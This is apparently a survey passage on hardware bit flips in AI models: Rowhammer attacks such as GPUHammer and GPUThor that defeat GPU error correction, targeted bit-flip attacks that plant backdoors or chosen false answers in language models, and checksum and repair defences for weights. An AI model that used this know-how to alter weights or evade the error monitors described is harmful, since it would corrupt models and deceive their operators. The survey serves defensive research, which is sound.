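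NaN ("not a number") is the easiest sign of corruption to detect, because it spreads through later calculations and a program can test for it directly. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaNs. Huang and colleagues saw another visible sign when a DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of models with one to eight billion parameters and sorted the damaged answers into four groups: meaningless tokens, mixed languages, fluent text with faulty reasoning, and answers that stopped too early. On mathematics problems, faulty reasoning was the most common failure at low bit-error rates. Language mixing and early stops appeared as the rate rose, and at high rates most damaged answers were meaningless tokens.

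On programming tasks, damaged answers mostly showed faulty reasoning at rates up to one flip per billion bits, and all were gibberish above that rate. In a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, one flip per billion bits is about 112 flips, of which about seven hit a top exponent bit. Flipping that bit can make a weight enormous, so a few such weights may explain the abrupt change.

The results at the lowest rates are harder to interpret. One flip per trillion bits gives the same model only about 0.1 flips on average, so most trials contained no fault. Some of the faulty reasoning was probably made up of mistakes the model would have made anyway. An operator has the same problem and can't tell from one fluent wrong answer whether the hardware or the model caused it.

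Accuracy scores can miss damage too. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that a model's accuracy could look stable under random flips while the quality of its text fell significantly. Tasks that needed more complex reasoning suffered more. The same problem affects models that generate video. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* reports that a single fault lowered overall performance by up to 3.7% and harmed the accuracy of what the video showed more than its visual quality.

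Comparing many answers can reveal a fault that isn't visible in any single one. Wang and colleagues measured how often a damaged model gave its most common answer. With one search method, at least 14 of the 64 flips in Llama 2 made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 10%. The repeated answer was usually "A", which looks normal on a multiple-choice test. But counting repeated answers would miss other damage. In Mistral, at least 31 flips from the same method cut accuracy by half or more without any one answer dominating.

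Meta describes a check on the model's internal values instead. It records the normal range of values for each neuron, a single unit of the network, and raises an alarm when the values fall outside that range. Because this takes a lot of computation, Meta suggests applying it to a sample of the work. The check should easily detect a weight that has grown by a factor of 2^128, but it would probably miss a fault like that of one ByteDance GPU, whose results were off by less than 0.001 on average.

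## Error-correcting memory against Rowhammer: GPUHammer and GPUThor

Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each block of data in memory, and the hardware checks the block against them on every read. Weights in GPU memory are therefore checked each time they are used, while an hourly hash leaves them unchecked between runs. The silent errors in ByteDance's training clusters did not come from its ECC memory, but those errors were accidental. Researchers at the University of Toronto have studied deliberate bit flips, first with an attack called GPUHammer in 2025 and then with a much stronger one, GPUThor, in 2026.

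### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation makes neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip refreshes the charge in every row at regular intervals, about every 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a nearby row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that the most sensitive cell they measured on an A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations. Memory makers have added circuits that detect frequently activated rows and refresh their neighbours early, but both GPUHammer and GPUThor got past them.

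### One, two or three wrong bits

The usual kind of ECC is a single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting code, or SECDED. A miniature version protects four data bits with four check bits. Three of the check bits sit at positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits fill positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The hardware sets each check bit so that its group of positions contains an even number of 1s:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
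- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The fourth check bit makes the number of 1s even across all eight bits.

The hardware repeats these counts when it reads the block. A check fails if an odd number of bits in its group have flipped. If only position 5 has flipped, checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 gives the position to repair. The overall count shows whether that repair is safe, because one flip makes it odd and two flips leave it even.

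| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Overall count | Hardware's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, which restores the data |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | Even | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7, which makes a fourth bit wrong |

With three flips, the same checks fail as if only position 7 had flipped. The hardware therefore flips position 7, logs a routine correction and passes on the wrong data. The block now has four wrong bits but passes every check, so if the hardware stores it, later reads will not detect the errors.

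### GPUHammer: eight flips on one card

Lin and colleagues tested four of the A6000's memory banks, which are separately operated groups of rows, for about 30 hours each with ECC turned off. They found eight bit flips, at least one in each bank and no two in the same row. Six of the eight turned a 0 into a 1, the direction that caused the damage in Hong and colleagues' experiments on image models.

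They then aimed four of these flips at five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, as customers do on some cloud services. For each model, they made 50 attempts, each hitting a different weight, and reported the worst result.

Two of the four flips landed on the top exponent bit, and either one cut every model's accuracy to 0.12% or less. ResNet50, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and to 0.02% with the other. Guessing among the 1,000 kinds of object would have scored 0.1%. The other two flips landed on fraction bits and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

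With one of the two exponent flips, eight attempts at choosing a weight were enough for the models to lose more than 99% of their accuracy on average. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the known flips fell on the top exponent bit in that format, although the team expected a longer search to find some that did.

### NVIDIA's advice and the price of ECC

All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). It added that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and its settings. An administrator can turn ECC on with one command and a restart.

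Error correction is off by default on the A6000 because it reduces speed and usable memory. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning programs, including a standard set of inference benchmarks, and a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth. With a 10% slowdown, an operator would need about 11% more cards to serve the same number of requests. Lin and colleagues put the memory taken up by the check bits at 6.25%, which is 3 GB on a 48 GB card.

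*GPUBreach* (2026), a later attack from the same university, targets cards with ECC off. The paper argues that people who have a card to themselves, or who don't run machine learning, may leave ECC off to avoid the overhead. Amazon's and Google's clouds also let a customer's virtual machine turn ECC off, so an operator who rents GPUs should check the setting on each machine.

### GPUThor: enough flips to overwhelm the code

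*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), published by the Toronto group in August 2026, describes an attack that causes thousands of times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. In tests of four banks on each of four workstation cards with ECC off, the attack caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer.

For ECC, how often several flips fall in the same protected block matters more than the total number of flips. The table counts 16-byte blocks. It also gives the number of double flips expected by chance if the flips were spread evenly over the memory.

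| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips found in four banks | Double flips expected by chance | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

If *n* flips fall at random among *N* blocks, about *n*²/(2*N*) pairs will share a block. A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks and had 14,311 flips on average, so we would expect about 12 double flips per bank by chance. The real counts are close to this, which suggests that most double flips are coincidences between separate weak cells.

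The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double flips. This is why ECC was a good defense in 2025 but inadequate a year later. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, the chance of even one double flip anywhere on an A6000 was less than one in ten thousand.

The team could test ECC only on the A6000, which it owned. It rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. With ECC on, four banks produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one silent corruption. Each bank took about a day to test, so detected errors came roughly once an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate one every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000.

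Press reports from August give lower figures because the first version of the paper covered only one bank. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports 11 detected errors and one silent corruption in a day. The final version also has only one silent corruption, out of 95 errors that ECC couldn't correct. One case is too few for a precise estimate, since it is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.03% to 6%.

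The silent corruption matched the last row of the miniature example. Three bits in one block had flipped, the hardware recorded a correctable error, and its repair corrupted a fourth bit. If four wrong bits fell at random among the eight 16-bit weights in such a block, the chance that at least one hit a top exponent bit would be about 23%. Most such corruptions would therefore do a model little harm, but some could ruin it.

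NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, so the team inferred the design from the errors. It concluded that every 32 bytes of data have two bytes of check bits, each of which protects 16 of the data bytes. One clue was that the hardware sometimes corrected two flips in the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED code over all of them could not do. But the conclusion can't be quite right, because a code that corrects every single flip and detects every double flip among 128 data bits needs at least nine check bits, and one byte supplies eight. Either the real design is more complicated, or some double flips also pass without an alarm.

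After an error is detected, programs already running on the GPU can keep using the wrong data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues also used GPUThor to gain full control of the host computer, which gave them the power to overwrite any weight, not only those GPUThor hits directly. According to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, NVIDIA's August guidance says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit this takeover. The team found that its method needed the IOMMU to be off when it used a detected error, but worked even with the IOMMU on when it used the silent corruption.

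### Error counts as a warning

The detected errors interrupt the service, but they also make this attack hard to hide. Triple flips are far rarer than double flips, which are far rarer than single flips. An attacker who hammers memory without knowing where its weak cells are will therefore cause many corrections and several crashes for each silent corruption.

On the four affected cards, one detected error stops every program on the GPU, which stays unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues calculate that hourly errors would put a cloud A6000 server out of service about 23% of the time, since a restart takes about 18 minutes on average. A restart clears both the detected error and any silent damage from GPU memory.

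The GPU also keeps a lasting record of detected errors, because it retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which covers returns of faulty cards, lists the events that raise a failure flag, including another error in a bank that has already replaced eight rows and a total of 512 replacements across the card. The A6000 in the ECC test raised the flag within 18 hours. Accidental faults would rarely use up a bank's spare rows that fast.

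Lin and colleagues recommend that administrators monitor two of these signals, corrected errors and row replacements. A sharp rise in either can reveal an attack. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the researchers advise treating a spike in corrected errors as an attack in progress. NVIDIA also recommends monitoring uncorrectable errors and unexpected GPU resets.

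Row replacement has an obvious blind spot, because only detected errors trigger it. A silent corruption leaves the list of replaced rows unchanged.

The corrected-error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. With ECC off, the A6000 gave more than 14,000 flips per bank, and each bank took about a day, so an attack at full strength could reach that point within hours. An operator who checks the count once a week might see a total that has not changed for days. It is better to read the counter every minute or so, which takes less than a fifth of a second each time, and to raise an alarm when it first climbs quickly.

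The corrected-error count is still the more useful signal against a careful attacker. The team showed that an attacker can find cells that will flip together without causing detected errors during the search, although this took about four days on the A6000. The search still flips single bits, which ECC corrects and counts, so an operator who watches only for crashes would miss about four days of warning.

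Nobody has published an alarm threshold for these counters or measured their false-alarm rate, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work. Failing memory would probably be the main source of false alarms, because it also causes corrected errors and row replacements. The pattern of errors may help to distinguish failing memory from an attack. A defective row should stop causing errors once the GPU has replaced it, while an attack can continue in other rows and should stop when a particular customer's program does. Comparing error times with the list of running jobs is a sensible first step in either case.

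### Other memory types and data-centre GPUs

The two papers report flips only on GPUs with GDDR6, a memory type common in workstation and gaming cards. Many large data-centre GPUs instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several layers of DRAM. The table combines the results of both papers with those of a laboratory study of HBM chips.

| Memory | Hardware tested | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
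| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On all four |
| GDDR6 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40 and Ada-generation workstation cards | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM2e | A100 | None |
| HBM2 | Six chips on laboratory boards, with ECC and refresh off | On all six |

The memory type alone doesn't predict whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 uses GDDR6 and is from the same GPU generation as the A6000, yet GPUThor caused no flips on it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the unaffected cards may not be susceptible, or may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might get past. They tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards.

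The A100 result comes from the GPUHammer paper, whose attack was much weaker than GPUThor's. The GPUThor paper lists only one GPU with HBM, the A30. CyberInsider (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, the same patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. Neither paper lists a test of HBM3, the memory in NVIDIA's H100, or of GDDR7, which newer gaming cards use.

*Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) shows that HBM is not inherently immune to Rowhammer. The researchers tested six HBM2 chips on programmable boards that gave them direct control of the memory. They turned off ECC and periodic refresh, which also disabled the chips' known Rowhammer defences. Every row they tested had bit flips. The most sensitive row needed 14,531 activations, which took 1.3 milliseconds, and the worst row had 247 wrong bits out of 8,192.

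That threshold is close to the 12,300 activations on the A6000, although the two teams measured it differently. HBM2 cells therefore seem about as easy to disturb as GDDR6 cells, so a data-centre GPU relies on the defences around its memory cells for protection. Olgun and colleagues found an undocumented defence in one of their chips and showed on a test board that an attacker could defeat it. No published attack has yet flipped bits in the HBM of a working GPU.

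The newer memory in the H100 (HBM3) and the RTX 5090 (GDDR7) has its own ECC inside the memory chip, separate from system-level ECC. In 2025, Lin and colleagues said these two GPUs were not currently affected. They reasoned that the internal ECC probably hides single flips, but warned that attacks causing several flips at once might get past it. GPUThor has since produced multiple flips at once on GDDR6.

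Nobody has shown that an attacker can cause triple flips on an A100. The paper argues only that if an attacker could, the A100's ECC would let some of them through silently, and its other reliability features wouldn't prevent that. Some press coverage nevertheless suggests that the A100 is already vulnerable. The Next Web cites another outlet's report that the attack can still work on A100 servers because they use the same class of ECC.

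Those other features change what an operator sees. On data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, an uncorrectable error normally stops only the program that encounters it, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* explains that the GPU marks the damaged area of memory as unusable and replaces the row at a later reset. A single crashed program is easier to dismiss as a software bug than a dead GPU is, so operators of these machines have more reason to collect the error counts automatically.

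An attacker's simplest route to another customer's weights is to share memory banks with that customer. According to *GPUHammer*, two existing NVIDIA features prevent this sharing. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer separate memory channels, and confidential computing reserves whole GPUs for one virtual machine. Neither feature helps if the hostile program runs inside the customer's own GPU allocation, for instance in a compromised Python package.

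A lasting fix requires new hardware, such as memory that can correct several wrong bits at once or count how often each row is activated. Lin and colleagues point out that stronger error-correcting codes would use more memory and bandwidth than the current one, which already slows some programs by up to 10%.

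## RADAR and its successors: checksums over weights during inference

Error-correcting memory misses some attacks, and many GPUs run with it turned off. An operator can add protection with software that checks the weights while the model runs. Researchers developed most of these checks for image classifiers with a few million weights. Language models have hundreds of times as many, which changes the checks' overhead and how well they can repair damage.

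### What a few chosen flips can do

In a bit-flip attack, the attacker flips a few bits that matter a lot to the model. Earlier work cited in *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) found that flipping 100 random bits in a classifier with 8-bit weights lowers its accuracy by less than 1%, but 13 chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, from about 70% to below 0.2%.

The number of flips needed varies between models. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, ran the attack 50 times on each of six classifiers, flipping bits each time until accuracy was no better than guessing. This took an average of 3 flips for MobileNetV2 and 90 for VGG11.

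Language models can be just as fragile. *BitFlipScope* cites an attack that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to zero with three bit flips. Users would quickly notice such a collapse, so newer attacks are designed to leave ordinary behaviour intact. One, SilentStriker, makes a model give wrong answers in fluent text.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, went further and changed only the answers to chosen questions. In their example, a model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers unrelated questions correctly. They needed fewer than 50 flips in tests on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, and report little or no harm to other answers. *Rotated Robustness* cites another attack that plants a backdoor with a single flip. Benchmarks would probably miss such changes, as they miss knowledge edits, so the operator has to check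 the weights directly.

The damage can also be physical. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot arm had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the clean model and in 16 of 20 after random changes to 100 weights. After 100 deliberately chosen changes, it failed every time.

### RADAR's two-bit signatures

RADAR checks 8-bit weights each time the processor fetches them from main memory. It works as follows:

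1. Before deployment, the program divides each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512. It takes the members of a group from places spread across the layer, so flips that are close together usually fall into different groups.
2. The program adds up the weights in each group. A secret 16-bit key determines which weights it counts with their sign reversed.
3. It keeps only two bits of each total as the group's signature, and stores the signatures in memory on the processor chip, which RADAR assumes the attacker can't reach.
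4. During inference, the program recomputes each group's signature and compares it with the stored one.
5. If they differ, the program sets every weight in the group to zero and carries on.

If *M* is the total, the two bits are ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2. The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The table applies this to the four weights from the first section (12, −5, 7 and 30), without the key.

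| Weights whose top bit flips | Total | Signature | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0, 0 | |
| 12 | −84 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| 12 and 7 | −212 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 12 and −5 | 44 | 0, 0 | No |

Flipping a weight's top bit changes the total by 128, which always changes the second bit of the signature. Two such flips in the same direction change the total by 256, which changes the first bit. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and leave the signature unchanged.

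A random key makes it harder to predict which pairs of flips cancel, but two top-bit flips in the same group still cancel about half the time, whichever directions they take. RADAR therefore depends mainly on spreading the weights so that two flips rarely share a group. Without spreading, it detected only about seven in ten flips in tests on ResNet-20, a small classifier, with groups of 64 weights.

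A two-bit checksum is enough to detect the attack RADAR targets because that attack mostly flips the most significant bits of weights. In a sample of 1,000 flips per model, all of the flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of those in ResNet-18 hit a most significant bit.

RADAR is much weaker against accidental flips. A flip in the second-highest bit changes the total by 64, which alters the signature only about half the time. The chance of detection halves with each lower bit, down to 1 in 128 for the lowest. RADAR would therefore detect about 25% of single flips spread randomly across the eight positions. Adding a third bit to the signature would also catch all single-bit flips in the second-highest position.

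### Detection, repair and cost on ResNet-18

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 a hundred times with ten bit flips each, and report that RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average.

Setting a failed group to zero also repaired most of the damage. The attack had cut the classifier's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and the repair raised it to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights. This works because most weights are close to zero anyway, whereas a flipped top bit makes a small weight very large. Groups of 128 weights brought accuracy back to 66.33%, since each alarm then removed fewer healthy weights, but they need four times as many signatures. (The paper's abstract gives a recovery to above 69%, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

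The signatures for groups of 512 weights take up 5.6 KB. On a simulated processor with eight small cores, the check increased inference time by 0.58%, or by 1.83% when it spread the weights across groups. The higher figure is the fairer one because RADAR reaches its best detection rate only with the spreading. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, would have increased inference time by about 10% and taken up 36.4 KB.

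### Hashing every weight, or only some layers

A hash detects many more kinds of change than a two-bit signature. In *ModelShield* (2021), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested a check that hashes every layer on the GPU after the model has processed an image. The program compares these hashes with the recorded ones before it releases the model's answer, and can reload the correct weights if the hashes don't match.

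The first version was far too slow. VGG-11 needed 21 milliseconds to classify an image, and checking its weights with SHA-256 took another 164 milliseconds. Switching to xxHash, a faster hash without cryptographic guarantees, reduced the check to 22 milliseconds.

The rest of the gain came from hashing parts of a layer at the same time. If a layer has *n* blocks of data, hashing them in sequence takes about *n* − 1 steps. If the GPU instead divides them into *c* chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the results together, it needs

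(*n*/*c* − 1) + (*c* − 1)

steps. This is smallest when *c* is the square root of *n*. With 10,000 blocks, for example, the number of steps falls from 9,999 to 198. The final version took 0.37 milliseconds for VGG-11, or 1.76% of the inference time. It added 0.12% for ResNet-20 and about 1% for MobileNetV2.

ModelShield stores its hashes in the same memory as the weights and uses no secret key. Guo and colleagues argue that this is safe against Rowhammer because the cells in a memory row can flip in only one direction, and forging a hash would require flips in both directions. They argue that an attacker can't restore the original weights before the check for the same reason. Neither argument applies to an intruder who can write to memory directly, as in the Eclypsium and Stealthium demonstrations.

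HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers where damage would do the most harm. It uses a simple 8-bit hash that takes in one weight at a time:

*h*ᵢ = *T*[*h*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ]

Here *x*ᵢ is the next weight, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash so far, and ⊕ marks the bits in which the two differ. *T* is a list of the numbers from 0 to 255 in shuffled order. Because no number appears twice in *T*, changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the hash stays the same. The program reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker can't work out the hash.

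HASHTAG detected every attack in its tests without a false alarm. To do this, it needed to check one layer each in VGG11 and AlexNet, two each in ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, three in ResNet-34, and five of the 53 in MobileNetV2. When it checked only three layers of MobileNetV2, it detected 96.2% of attacks. The hashes and their tables took up at most 1.3 KB, and the check added less than 1% to inference time on a small embedded computer.

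In those results, an attack counts as detected if at least one of its flips falls in a checked layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar used the standard attack, which doesn't try to avoid those layers. HASHTAG doesn't check the other 48 layers of MobileNetV2, so it would miss an accidental flip in any of them.

### Decoy neurons, program code and clean copies

NeuroPots is instead designed to lure attacks to weights that it monitors. According to *BitFlipScope*, it strengthens the signals of selected neurons so that an attacker will probably target them. When one of these decoys changes, the program restores it from a clean copy. A comparison in *BITSHIELD*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, reports that NeuroPots stopped every weight attack, with a 3.93% slowdown and a 1.38% loss of accuracy in the undisturbed model. Random faults are no more likely to hit a decoy than any other weight, so NeuroPots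 is of little use against accidental corruption.

BitShield, published in 2025, also protects the program that runs the model. Companies often compile a model and its instructions into a single executable file, and bit flips in the instructions can be as harmful as flips in the weights. Chen and colleagues flipped every bit of the code in 13 such executables, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of these single flips reduced an image classifier to guessing. A flip can also make the program skip a checksum comparison, which would disable a check like RADAR's without changing any weights or signatures.

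BitShield has two defences. The first computes a checksum of the code before each layer runs and crashes the program if the checksum is wrong. The second checks whether the model's internal behaviour falls within the range recorded on normal data. The program needs the correct code checksum to decode some of the numbers in the second check, so changing the code disturbs the result even if the attacker disables the first defence.

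BitShield reduced the success rate of simulated attacks on ten executables from 98.75% to 2.49%. It stopped all attacks on the code, but 7.48% of attacks on the weights still worked. The 97.51% stopped overall includes the roughly one-third of attempts in which the attacker found no usable bits to flip, so it is higher than the detection rate. BitShield detected about 93% of the attacks that went ahead.

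BitShield slowed inference by 2.47% on average and by 8.22% in the worst case. At its normal setting, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images. But it flagged 1.32% of unfamiliar images given to one model, because it checks the model's behaviour instead of comparing stored bits.

*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is for small computers in places such as satellites and drones, where radiation or unstable voltage flips random bits. It keeps a clean copy of the weights in the CPU's memory. After each layer runs, it copies that layer's weights back from the GPU and compares them with the clean copy while the next layer runs. It also protects the most vulnerable intermediate results by placing them in a small area of reliable memory, about 5 to 6 MB on one NVIDIA chip.

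Three bit flips cut the tested models' accuracy to below 5% without SAVE, but with it they stayed accurate after as many as 4,096 flips in consecutive bits. SAVE made inference about 8% slower on average and added 20% to the CPU's workload.

| Design | What it checks | Tested on | Result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All weights, in groups | ResNet-18 | 9.6 of 10 chosen flips detected | 1.83% |
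| ModelShield | All weights, by layer | Three image classifiers | All flips detected | 0.12% to 1.76% |
| HASHTAG | One to five layers | Six image classifiers | All attacks detected | Under 1% |
| NeuroPots | Decoy neurons | Image classifiers | All weight attacks stopped | 3.93% |
| BitShield | Program code and the model's behaviour | Ten compiled image classifiers | 97.51% of attacks stopped | 2.47% on average |
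| SAVE | Weights and intermediate results | Vision and robotics models | Accuracy kept after up to 4,096 random flips | About 8% |

The percentages for added time come from different processors and models, so they don't rank the designs.

### Why the cost rises in language models

*Rotated Robustness* includes the most useful measurements of RADAR on language models. They come from an NVIDIA H200 GPU that handled eight requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens.

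| Model | Added time to process the prompt | Normal time per output step | Added time per output step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 2.2% | 4.33 ms | −1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.4% | 13.85 ms | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4% | 35.73 ms | 123.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.9% | 55.39 ms | 130.8% |

The check costs little while the model processes the prompt, because the GPU uses each weight for thousands of tokens and spends most of its time on arithmetic. When the model writes its answer, the GPU has to read nearly all the weights to produce just one token for each request. RADAR reads them a second time for the checksum, which roughly doubles the work of fetching them. (The small gain for OPT-125M is probably noise.)

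By these figures, a 500-token answer from Qwen2.5 7B would take about 41 seconds instead of 19. This may overstate the slowdown from a well-tuned version, since *Rotated Robustness* proposes a rival defence and its version of RADAR computes the signatures separately from the multiplication. Hardware could avoid the second read by checking weights as they arrive for the calculation, as in the SILK design by Qi and colleagues.

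An operator can also check less often. One check of Qwen2.5 7B takes about 44 milliseconds, so checking every 100 tokens would add about 1.2% to generation time. An alarm could then be up to 100 tokens, or nearly four seconds, late. A single check at the end of a 500-token answer would add about 0.2%, but the server would have to hold back the whole answer until the check finished, whereas chat services usually show text as the model generates it.

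The signatures for a large model take up little space, but storing them securely is harder. At two bits for every 512 weights, a model with seven billion weights needs about 3.4 MB of signatures. That is only 0.049% of the model's size, but it is 600 times as much as ResNet-18 needs, and RADAR assumes the signatures fit in protected on-chip memory. In GPU memory, they would be as exposed as the weights. More detailed codes take up far more space. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* estimates that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add 0.9 GB to a model of this size.

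SAVE's method of copying weights back to the CPU would also be slow for language models. Over a 50 GB per second link, copying the weights of Qwen2.5 7B takes about 130 milliseconds, or nearly four output steps. Zheng and colleagues left language models to future work, partly because they expect users to recognise irrelevant answers easily. Users may notice gibberish, but the SilentStriker and TFL attacks make models give wrong answers that read normally.

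### Testing the model with a fixed input

A model's calculations can serve as a checksum. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a language model on a fixed test input of about 200 tokens and has it generate one token. It records the last layer's output when the weights are good, and raises an alarm if a later run produces a different output. The test runs after the model has generated an answer but before the user receives it.

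LM-Fix detected more than 94% of single bit flips across the models tested, and nearly all cases with several flips. For Llama 3.2 3B, it detected more than 97% of 500,000 random single flips, compared with roughly 25% estimated for RADAR. LM-Fix detects more because nearly every weight influences the numbers in the last layer. The test increased running time by 1% to 7.7%.

LM-Fix can catch an attack that preserves a model's ordinary answers, because it compares the exact numbers behind the answer, which can change even when the answer stays the same. It can also reveal errors in the GPU's cache or arithmetic that leave the stored weights intact. Like ByteDance's comparison of training runs, it works only if healthy GPUs produce identical bits. *BitFlipScope* notes that LM-Fix can also miss flips with little effect, and that a single fixed input may not exercise some parts of the model.

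Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that an operator could run the test less often because Rowhammer attacks are slow, citing the 30 hours that GPUHammer took for each memory bank. But most of that time went into finding weak cells, which an attacker can do before targeting a model, so the delay protects the operator less than it seems to.

### The cache beside the weights

Weight checksums don't cover a language model server's KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The server can reuse these results for other requests, so a flipped bit in the cache can affect several users even when every weight is correct.

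*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tests a checksum for this cache. The CPU checks each block when it schedules a request, which leaves a short gap before the GPU reads the block. The tests ran one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, checking a block would require transferring its 2.25 MB between the two, so the measured slowdown is a lower limit. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving program involved, declined a proposed patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

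### Repair after an alarm

The safest response to an alarm is to stop inference and reload the weights from a verified file. Reloading takes time, especially for a large model, so several of these designs are meant to repair the weights in place.

RADAR's method of setting groups to zero works badly when flips are common. *Rotated Robustness* tested it on four language models by flipping a random 0.03% of the weights' bits in each of 1,000 trials. Without protection, Llama 2 7B collapsed in 0.1% of the trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 3.4%. With RADAR, all four models collapsed in every trial.

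A group of 512 weights contains 4,096 bits, so it receives 1.2 flips on average at this rate. RADAR would then set roughly a quarter of all groups to zero, although most of those groups had only minor damage. Operators would normally see a far lower error rate, and zeroing one group in a seven-billion-weight model would probably do little harm. A sensible rule is to repair the failed groups if there are only a few and reload the model if there are many.

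LM-Fix can restore the exact weights. It first clears the cache in case the error is there, then runs the test input again and compares each layer's output with a recorded one to find the damaged layer. Further tests narrow the search to rows and columns of the layer's weight matrix, and the damaged weights are where they cross. LM-Fix then calculates the original values by solving a set of linear equations, treating the stored bits as whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The data it needs are 1.9% to 5% of the model's size.

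BitFlipScope looks for damage in a model that an operator already knows or suspects is faulty. If a clean copy is available, it runs the same input through both models and compares their internal results layer by layer. The results start to diverge at the damaged layer. BitFlipScope then hashes the tensors in the affected part and compares individual weights only in tensors whose hashes don't match the clean copy's. This located every fault in tests on Llama models with three and eight billion weights, and replacing the damaged tensor restored full accuracy. An operator who had recorded a hash for each tensor could find the damaged one more simply by hashing them all again.

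When no clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope makes each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measures how the model's error changes. A damaged block stands out because strengthening it increases the error sharply, while weakening it reduces the error. The full search tries eight settings per block, or 256 runs for a model with 32 blocks, although two settings per block seem to be enough. BitFlipScope found the right block in all eight single-fault tests and flagged none in a clean model.

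The repair is then to switch off the whole block. In Llama 3.2 3B, one flip cut MMLU accuracy from 61.0% to 3.2%, and switching off the block raised it to 51.0%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 3.9% and recovered to 56.0%. The recovered accuracy is good enough for emergency use, but both flips were very destructive. A change that affects only one answer, like TFL's, might not make a block stand out.

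*SANAI* (2026) stores error-correcting data inside the weights, so the program can correct flipped bits before the model uses the weights. At a random bit error rate of 8%, the protected Qwen2.5 7B kept a perplexity of 8.32, while the unprotected model's rose to about a million. In some other runs, accuracy fell at an error rate of 6% because part of the correcting data was in layers that the scheme also had to protect.

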